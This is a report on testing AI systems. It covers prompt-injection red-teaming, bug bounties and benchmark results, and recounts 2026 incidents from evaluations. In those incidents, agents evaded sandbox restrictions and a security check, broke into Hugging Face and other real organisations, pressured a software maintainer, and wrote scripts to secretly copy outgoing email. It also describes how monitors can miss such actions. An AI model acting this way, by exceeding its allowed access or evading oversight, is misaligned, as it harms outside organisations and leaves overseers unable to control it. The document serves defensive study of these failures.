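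Some kinds of attack can also succeed far more often than the average. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct injections that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI says they now succeed less than 10% of the time against Sol. If the true figure is close to 10%, this class works about 200 times as often as the average attack by GPT-Red.

### Why resisting one attacker is not enough

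GPT-5.6 Sol trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so its low failure rate against GPT-Red may reflect familiarity with that attacker. A low average can also hide a rare weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one style of attack makes up 0.1% of GPT-Red's attempts, and that Sol fails on 40% of those and 0.01% of the rest. Its overall failure rate would be about 0.05%, but an attacker who used only that style would succeed 40% of the time.

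Training GPT-Red further against Sol would probably shift it towards the rare style, because that style would earn more rewards. But by OpenAI's account, GPT-Red finished training before Sol began to learn from its attacks. GPT-Red can still revise an attack after seeing a response, which makes it more demanding than a fixed list, but it cannot learn lasting lessons from Sol's defences. Google's results show how much a fresh search can matter, and the equivalent test for OpenAI would be to train a new attacker against the finished Sol.

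OpenAI's own experience supports this objection, because its models' resistance to earlier attackers did not protect them from a later one. The company had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.3, yet the finished GPT-Red could break nearly all its models up to and including GPT-5.5.

A competitor's results also suggest that the gains are narrower than the 0.05% figure implies. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from a benchmark that allows the attacker up to 15 attempts.

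| Model | Maker | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Sol did hardly any better than GPT-5.5 on this benchmark, although OpenAI had reported a large improvement against GPT-Red. The benchmark and GPT-Red's direct injections may test different weaknesses. Anthropic has an interest in a table with its own models at the top, but a bias towards Claude would not easily explain such a small difference between two OpenAI models on the same test.

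A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every scenario had carried that same risk on each of 15 independent attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in 38% of scenarios. The attacker actually succeeded in 20%, which suggests that Sol was very vulnerable in some scenarios and resistant in others.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports another test, which uses known injections. Sol resisted all the injections that arrived through connectors, which link the model to services such as email, while GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9%. GPT-5.5 had already scored 100%, so the connector test can no longer show improvement. On a harder set, for search and calls to other software, Sol resisted 91.0% and the cheaper Terra 94.6%. Anthropic's benchmark ranked the two models in the opposite order, so a customer who relied on just one of these tests could easily pick the wrong model.

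### Competitions and bug bounties

Public competitions add attackers whom the developer did not train. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest that OpenAI later copied. The company Gray Swan ran it over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing the attack in its final answer. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking.

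All 13 models failed at least once. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and in 8.5% of those on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all 37. Anthropic could truthfully have advertised a rate of either 0.5% or 35%, so anyone reporting an attack success rate should say what it counts.

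Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest. If people had been running out of ways to attack a model, successes against it should have levelled off. But the steady rise does not prove that they kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and a contestant could reuse a successful attack with small changes. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

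Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models. The attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a robust model with attacks collected from weaker ones will therefore see few of them succeed, but that result is weak evidence that the model is secure.

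The contest gave attackers more information than they would usually have, because they could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. That claim seems too strong, because criminals can spend months on one target and use better tools, and GPT-Red later did far better than the human testers. The contest was also only partly independent. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers helped with it, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper with staff of the UK and US government AI institutes.

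A competition's attacks can become a fixed test. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that an earlier Gray Swan contest produced about 60,000 policy violations, or one in every 25 chats. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) turned the contest's results into a benchmark. Zou warns that fixed benchmarks give a false sense of security, so the organisers now repeat the contest with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August.

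Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, can extend this testing from scenarios built by contest organisers to finished products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week Gray Swan bounty for injections against the agent software that people use. This tests a deployed system better than a contest does, because a weakness in the model may do no harm if another safeguard stops the action, and the software around the model may have flaws of its own. The report calls the bounty the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, but Reflection, the company behind Beam, helped pay for it.

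Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 prompt-injection attempts in a public challenge. By the rule of three from the opening section, this result puts the success rate of similar attempts below about 0.05%. But Willison warned that a more sophisticated approach might still get through, and advised against using such a system wherever an injection could cause irreversible damage.

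### Testing after launch

The competitions test selected models at intervals, but a company can attack its own product every day. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI promises to run automated red teaming continuously while the models are in use, and to reproduce, fix and retest reported weaknesses. The promise appears in a discussion of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help its developer has prohibited. It does not specify how often OpenAI will attack its agents with prompt injections or whether it will publish the results.

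The jailbreak tests are still a useful guide to what such a programme can achieve. Before launch, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip searching for jailbreaks that work across many requests. The best one initially had a 10% success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and further safeguards reduced this to zero. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found jailbreaks of this general kind in every round of its own tests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one the institute reported, but the institute expects more testing to turn up similar ones. The institute's search was easier because it could see details of the safeguards that real attackers cannot.

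Outsiders could judge such programmes more easily if companies reported their results in the same way. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published before GPT-5.6 came out. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, some after as many as 200 attempts. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks through connectors. Google's documents for Gemini 3 had no injection results, and Meta had used a public set of 97 agent tasks. A single score can hide how much the risk rises when an attacker tries repeatedly. On Anthropic's benchmark, the attack success rate against Sol was 3.1% for one attempt but reached 20% within 15.

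### Can faster repair make up for the lack of a cure?

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The NCSC's David C thinks developers may never be able to stop it the way they can stop SQL injection, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Schneier says that prevention is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

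OpenAI argues that it can still reduce the real risk by finding attacks before criminals do and fixing the weaknesses quickly. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose attackers discover 12 working attacks a year and each works for 150 days, roughly the time Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak. On an average day, about five attacks would be usable (12 × 150/365). If fixes took a week, the average would fall to 0.23, so on most days there would be none. Internal testing can also reduce the number of attacks that attackers discover first.

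However, a successful injection may do its damage within minutes, and a later repair cannot recall an email full of tax records. The calculation also assumes that each repair works. Microsoft's first repair did not fully work, and retraining a model may protect it only against attacks similar to those it has seen. OpenAI has not published its repair times or the number of real attacks on Atlas users, so its claim is plausible but unproven.

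David C puts more weight on limiting what a successful attack can do. He recommends using ordinary software, outside the language model, to restrict which actions an agent can take. One simple rule is that an agent reading somebody's message should have no more power than that person. An assistant summarising a stranger's email would then be unable to open private files or send messages, even if the injection fooled the model. He says a business that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

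Strict limits would remove much of what makes Atlas useful, since people want a browser agent to read their mail and act on it. OpenAI offers a weaker version of the same protection by advising people to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, give it narrow tasks, and check carefully when it asks for confirmation before sending an email or buying something. These measures depend on users, who may stop reading the requests after approving a few dozen harmless ones. The NCSC's approach is safer for actions that nobody can undo, because a limit in the software still works when the user is tired or the attack is new.

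Limits and quick repairs can also support each other. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, and their early attempts may leave failed tool calls in the logs. An operator who monitors these failures could discover an attack while the attacker is still developing it. OpenAI says it can feed techniques it sees in real attacks into the Atlas loop, so even a failed attempt on one user could help it protect others.

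## When agents run longer and tests touch real systems

An agent can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. While working on a legitimate task, it may get past an obstacle in a way nobody authorised. Agents that work alone for hours or days have many more chances to do this than a chatbot that answers one question. In 2026, several did so during safety tests and broke into the systems of organisations not involved in them.

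### Small risks over many steps

Suppose an agent has the same small chance p of doing something harmful at every step, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one harmful step in a run of n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.01%, the chance that a run goes wrong is about 1% over 100 steps and 63% over 10,000. A developer whose tests stop at 100 steps would see about one bad run in 100, and might release an agent that goes wrong in most 10,000-step runs.

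The steps in a real run are not independent, and their dependence can make long runs much safer or more dangerous than the formula implies. The table compares three invented agents.

| Risk at each step | At least one failure in 100 steps | In 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1% in one run out of 100, zero in the others | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Starts at 0.01% and rises by 0.01 points every 1,000 steps | 1.0% | 99.8% |

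The second agent has the same average risk per step as the first, but all of that risk is in a few runs, perhaps because those tasks have no solution. Testers would learn a lot more about this agent from a wider range of tasks, but little more from longer tests. A bad run of 10,000 steps would also contain about 100 harmful steps, so its failures would be rare but serious. The third agent gets worse as it works, but it looks the same as the first on a 100-step test.

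Some evidence supports the third pattern. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept its behaviour within bounds for longer.

### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

That account, dated 20 July, concerns an internal OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited use by staff, it did things that none of the company's pre-deployment tests had shown, and OpenAI paused access to it.

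In one case, staff told the model to work on a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions said to post on GitHub, a public site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions on its sandbox, the isolated computing environment it ran in, and then posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. The failure resembles a prompt injection, except that nobody wrote the instructions as an attack. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

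In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it found a way around the check and wrote openly that it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable alone, so a safeguard that approves or blocks actions one at a time could miss their combined effect.

OpenAI turned the incidents into adversarial tests closer in length and content to real runs. The company says models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use, though it gives no figures. It also added a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

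To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. But the model does not always misbehave again in a replay, because its choices vary and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without bad actions may therefore mean only that the model behaved better that time. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop in one computing workspace. No safeguard intervened, and the command failed because it timed out.

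OpenAI then restored limited access for its staff and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks. But it had deliberately left these safeguards off during its cybersecurity evaluations, where a more serious failure was already under way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing such work, to measure the most they could do (OpenAI, 2026). The main model involved was an internal research model that the company never planned to release.

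OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity causes an outage. The security team opens an incident and starts repairs. |
| 8 July | With the service rebuilt and tests running again, agents have regained internet access and a way to exchange messages. |
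| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it had detected and stopped itself. |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible nine days after the break-in began. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

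The first warning had come about eight weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI, the people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. They repaired the damaged service and let testing resume, so the conditions that had led to the outage remained.

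The choice of tasks contributed too. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. This fits the second agent in the table, whose risk falls mostly in a few runs. The agents gained nothing by persisting. Most had already found the required answer, some of them days earlier, but wrongly believed that the grader would require more.

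The agents also shared discoveries and divided up work, so an agent that might have given up alone could continue with what another had found. Treating 1,000 parallel runs as 1,000 independent chances of failure would miss this, because one agent's success can spread to the rest.

OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The test had measured a very different system from the one the public uses. OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitors were not running on these evaluations, and the claim may be optimistic because OpenAI had improved its monitoring knowing what the agents had done.

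Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That window excludes the warnings in May. It also excludes most of the following week, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The company began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

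In one set of exercises, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that everything was a simulation and that Claude had no internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In one incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour.

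Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July and had reached two of them by the time it published its account. Neither had noticed anything, and without the review they might never have found out.

Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. They did not occur independently, since four of the six came from a single exercise in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website. If such runs had occurred independently at that rate, a set of 3,000 tests would have had a 12% chance of including at least one, and a tester would have needed about 70,000 tests for a 95% chance.

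The first review was also incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic relied on to search the records missed a set of runs that had internet access. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff found a fourth incident in those runs, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The runs in the four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

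Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them. It now thought the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task.

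Rerunning parts of the incidents was more informative than reading them. One research model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued. Another model, Mythos 5, acknowledged a greater risk of real harm when Anthropic made the evidence clearer, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

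Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release tests had suggested misbehaviour this serious. The company had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so it built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took such action only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result is uncertain evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

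### Incidents at other testers

A test can also affect outsiders when its internet access is intentional. In July, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. After its first attempts failed, the model tried to insert harmful code into a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The attempt failed. When Anthropic replayed the exercise from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Kumari also lists a case involving Meta's Muse Spark among those that exposed weak test environments and access controls.

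Google's Gemini 4 Argon was reportedly involved in a test that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran that autumn. GeekWeek's Polish-language article *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the company asked agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the benchmark, whose staff noticed the traffic. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. Epoch AI has not independently confirmed which models took part.

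### Making the tests safer

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

1. Run the test in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
2. Have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Tell it to stop and report if it gets out.
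3. Confirm that the task has a solution.
4. State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes outside the limits.

The wording in step 4 matters because "You do not have internet access" is false if someone has left a connection open. A model that relies on that statement may then treat real websites as part of the exercise. The instruction "You should not access the internet" applies whether or not the connection works.

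Testers also have to limit how long agents run and how many run at once. Suppose a tester can run ten million steps in total. If the risk per step never changes, either 100,000 short runs or 1,000 long ones would produce about 1,000 harmful steps. For the agent that gets worse as it works, the short runs would produce about 1,050 and the long runs about 6,000. Short runs are much safer for that agent, but testers using only short runs would not find its late failures. A tester could start with a few short runs and lengthen them only after people have investigated every alarm.

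Supervision has to be fast enough to prevent harm. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The agents that probed Epoch AI's website sent 36,411 requests to a decoy in three hours, an average of about 6,000 every 30 minutes. Anthropic's newer monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, which is safer when an agent can do lasting harm in minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

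A second safeguard adds less protection if the same cause can make both fail. Suppose a sandbox fails in one run out of 1,000 and a monitor misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed once in 10,000 runs. If the cause of the escapes also makes the monitor miss half of them, one goes unnoticed once in 2,000 runs. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. A record of network traffic does not depend on whether the model thinks its environment is real.

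Outside organisations affected by a breach need to hear about it quickly, because they may be the only ones able to limit the damage. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations within three days of finding the first three incidents, but this was about three months after the earliest incident. Testers therefore also need to search old records for breaches they missed. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. OpenAI's wider review has led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

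### Pauses and restarts

Both companies paused training as well as tests, because training also lets models use tools over long runs.

| Company | What it paused | What restarted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff access to the long-running model | Limited access, several weeks before 20 July |
| OpenAI | ExploitGym runs, from 19 July, and later some training of models meant for release | Some research work by 26 August, but not the largest planned training run |
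| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models, in September | Both on 1 October, with internet access restricted |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations, from 23 July | Internal and outside evaluations by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Most training by 31 August |

In August, OpenAI said that many training runs and evaluations for its Astra models would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work would move first.

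The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the decision on 26 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents from the summer. OpenAI later said the pause lasted 11 days, so it would have begun around 20 September.

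Before it resumed model training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made repairs and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. But The Straits Times reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood earlier in the year had found a weakness that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

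*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees for safety reviews. This may make outside checks at Anthropic easier.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent wrote the scripts after software reset its context, the text it was working from, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist prompt injections, in which case fixing one weakness had created another. A short test could easily miss this failure because it might end before a reset.

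## How to design a continuous testing programme

Frequent testing helps only if the tests can reach the failures, so developers have to keep revising their tests as the system, its users and its attackers change. The work runs in a cycle:

1. Record every component of the deployed system and its version.
2. Write each requirement as a failure that a test can detect.
3. Decide what will trigger a round of tests.
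4. Draw tests from past failures, recent traffic, generated attacks and human testers.
5. Run them through the software that serves the public.
6. Release the new version gradually.
7. Roll back if failures reach a threshold chosen beforehand.
8. Add each new failure to the regression suite.

### Components, requirements and triggers

The record should list the model, its instructions, data sources, tools, filters, default settings and serving software, along with any model that grades the tests. Engineers need this information for each request and for the product as a whole. A service with three models, four personalities and two kinds of chip has 24 configurations, and a complaint is hard to investigate if nobody knows which one produced the answer. The record has to contain the instructions exactly as they reached the model, including any lines that other code added, as happened with Grok.

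A requirement such as "the assistant should handle distress safely" is too vague to test. A testable version specifies the input, the state, the configuration, what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable. For example, a developer could simulate 500 conversations with the public version, each with a user who mentions suicide early and keeps talking for 50 messages, and require that no reply gives information about methods. Even if the test found no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.6%.

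Each rule against harmful answers also needs a matching test with harmless requests that the system should answer, such as how much paracetamol is safe to take. Without these tests, a system that refuses everything could pass the safety tests.

A change to any recorded component should trigger tests before release. Scheduled tests can catch unannounced changes, such as a provider's update to a hosted model. An incident should prompt a search for the same weakness, even if it happened at another company. The Hugging Face attack, for example, prompted such a search at Anthropic.

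The trigger for a shift in inputs is the hardest to set. Leest and colleagues report that engineers often rely on personal judgement, using rules such as alerting when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, and record their reasons only in Slack messages or private notes. Statistical tests raise too many alerts when they don't account for what is normal for the business. They can also miss a failure that affects only a small group of users, because the overall figures barely change. Separate alarms for important groups would help catch these failures but would produce still more alerts, so each alarm needs somebody who can explain its threshold.

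### Where the tests come from

Rerunning tests based on past failures shows whether an old problem has returned. Checking recent traffic shows how often users encounter failures. Generated attacks can reveal weaknesses that ordinary users rarely reach, and models trained to attack can find them faster than people. Human testers can notice a problem that nobody has defined yet, as OpenAI's experts did with GPT-4o.

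A testing programme should keep results from ordinary conversations separate from results from deliberate attacks. Suppose a team samples 900 ordinary conversations and finds one failure, then runs 100 attacks, of which 30 succeed. The combined failure rate is 3.1%, which describes neither ordinary use nor the risk from an attacker.

Recent traffic is the most awkward source because it contains people's private conversations. Removing names may not be enough. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user. A team can ask users for permission, or have people write new requests modelled on common real ones. The new requests protect privacy better but may omit the unusual details that caused a failure. Somebody also has to determine the right answers, which are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment.

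### From a test result to a release

Tests should use the same instructions, filters, default settings and servers as requests from the public. Anthropic's staff missed faults in Claude Code partly because many of them had a different version from the public. Tests should also imitate how people use the product, including long breaks. If an agent could reach outside systems, its developer should instead test it in an isolated copy of the live system and list every difference between the two, because the tests don't cover those differences.

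A canary release, which gives an update to a small share of users first, can catch some of the failures that tests missed. Suppose a chatbot normally fails in 0.1% of conversations and the new version first handles 20,000 of them. If the update hasn't changed the failure rate, the team should expect about 20 failures. Rolling back at 33 failures would reverse only about one in 200 such updates, but would catch a doubled failure rate about 88% of the time. These figures assume that the team recognises every failure, which is much easier for a crash than for bad advice.

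The team should choose the threshold before it sees the results, because people who want to launch can usually find a reason to discount a bad number. GPT-5.6 did worse on self-harm in simulations, but OpenAI saw no such change in live use. With a threshold, OpenAI would have had to decide beforehand how much live results could count against a failed test, though the threshold would not have shown which evidence was right.

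Teams also need to practise rollbacks, partly because the old version must be able to read any memories or files the new one has saved.

When engineers find a new failure, they should save the input, the earlier conversation, the configuration and the full answer. They should also write several variants of the input, since a repair may work only for the original wording. They then add the original and the variants to the regression suite and repeat the cycle with the repaired version.

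### What conventional software shows

The best evidence for retesting after every change comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has tested open-source software since 2016. It builds the current version of each project and fuzzes it daily. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find any that cause a fault. A small program called a harness feeds the inputs to the software. The fuzzer makes small changes to an input, keeps the versions that reach new parts of the code, and changes those again.

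*An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects. The developers had already run their own tests on those projects.

In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, Zhu and Böhme (2021) examined about 23,000 bug reports from the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz and found that 77% concerned regressions, meaning bugs they could trace to a specific code change. A newly added project typically produced two or three reports a day at first, then three or four a week. Regressions accounted for 20% of first bugs, but their share rose to 92% after a few hundred reports.

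*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), which covers about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects, found that many bugs were present before continuous fuzzing began, which explains the high rate of early discoveries. Early testing mostly removed these older bugs, while later testing mostly caught new ones, so a project that stopped after the first burst of discoveries would have missed the new bugs that kept appearing.

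Zhu and Böhme argue that only a rising rate of regressions can explain the constant flow of reports. This claim may be too strong, because better fuzzers and harnesses can also uncover old bugs. But the share of bugs they traced to a particular change grew, which supports their main point.

The 77% figure should not be applied to AI systems. OSS-Fuzz mostly looks for faults that a program can recognise, such as a crash or an illegal use of memory. A grader has to judge whether a chatbot has flattered someone into a bad decision, and may be wrong. A crash also usually recurs when an engineer repeats the input, so software can test successive versions and find the change that caused it. If a chatbot fails in 2% of runs, the engineer has to run each version many times to find which change caused the failure.

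Fuzzers can also concentrate on new code. Zhu and Böhme found that most code never changes, and they designed a fuzzer that prioritizes code that has changed recently or often. But retraining can alter all of a model's weights, leaving no old part that testers can safely ignore.

Repairs to AI models are also less certain. A programmer can often remove a bug by correcting a few lines, but retraining a model to fix one failure may cause another elsewhere. The reports that Zhu and Böhme studied concern faults in code, while AI developers also have to retest when only the users or attackers have changed.

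### How often to test

Suppose tests run every T days, and each test independently detects a particular fault with probability d. If the fault is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, the next test comes T/2 days later on average. Detection takes an average of 1/d tests, so after that first test there are on average 1/d − 1 further waits of T days. The average time before detection is

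T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

The table applies the formula to a fault that causes 1,000 failures a day.

| Tests | Chance that each detects the fault (d) | Average days undetected | Failures before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 0.9 | 18.3 | 18,300 |
| Weekly | 0.5 | 10.5 | 10,500 |
| Weekly | 0.9 | 4.3 | 4,300 |
| Daily | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| Daily | 0.9 | 0.6 | 600 |

Daily tests that catch a fault half the time find it sooner, on average, than weekly tests that catch it 90% of the time. Some faults take much longer than average to find. With weekly tests and a 50% chance of detection (d = 0.5), for example, one fault in 16 would go undetected through four tests in a row.

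Developers can often choose between a few large rounds of tests and many small ones. Suppose a fault makes 1% of test requests fail visibly, and the developer can send 231 requests a week. Sending them all at once gives each round about a 90% chance of catching the fault, with an average delay before detection of 4.3 days. Sending 33 a day gives each round only a 28% chance, but cuts the average delay to 3.0 days. Small daily rounds are therefore better for failures that are obvious when they occur, but they are a poor way to measure a small fall in a score, which can take hundreds of paired tasks. A sensible schedule might use a small daily round for severe failures and a large weekly or monthly one for gradual decline.

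Testing before each release reduces exposure further. If a pre-release test also has a 50% chance of catching the fault, half of such faults never reach users. Those faults count as zero days of exposure, so the average under weekly tests falls from 10.5 days to 5.25.

All of this assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching a given fault. Suppose instead that d averages 0.5 because the tests always catch half of all faults and never catch the rest. Moving from weekly to daily tests would cut the delay for the detectable half from 3.5 days to 0.5, but the other half would remain until a user complained. A test without a long pause could not have triggered the caching bug in Claude Code, even if it ran every hour. Once a suite runs daily, new kinds of test are likely to be more useful than extra repetitions.

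### Measures that mean something

The number of failures found is a poor measure of whether a programme is working, because it may fall either when the system improves or when the tests become outdated. Four other measures are more useful, provided the team defines them carefully.

Attack success rates are comparable only if the attacker has the same number of attempts, computing power, time and knowledge of the target in each test. Otherwise a company could make its model appear much safer by allowing fewer attempts. It helps to report results for an attacker that stays the same between tests, to show whether the defences have improved against it, and for the best attacker now available, to give a better idea of the current risk.

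Time to detect should be measured from when a fault went live, which engineers may only be able to establish afterwards from the records. If the clock starts at the first alert, a fault that went unnoticed for a month can seem to have been caught quickly. The average also leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, which are often the ones that take longest to detect. A team can partly correct for this by planting known faults in a private copy of the system, or by running its current tests on old versions it knows to be faulty. The share of these faults that the tests catch is an estimate of d, although faults that engineers think to plant are probably easier to find than the ones they overlook.

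The programme should measure time to repair up to the point when every user has a working version. Anthropic began to fix its 2025 routing fault on 4 September but did not finish on its own platform until 16 September. The repair also has to withstand new attacks. For example, Microsoft's first attempt to fix the EchoLeak vulnerability left further problems.

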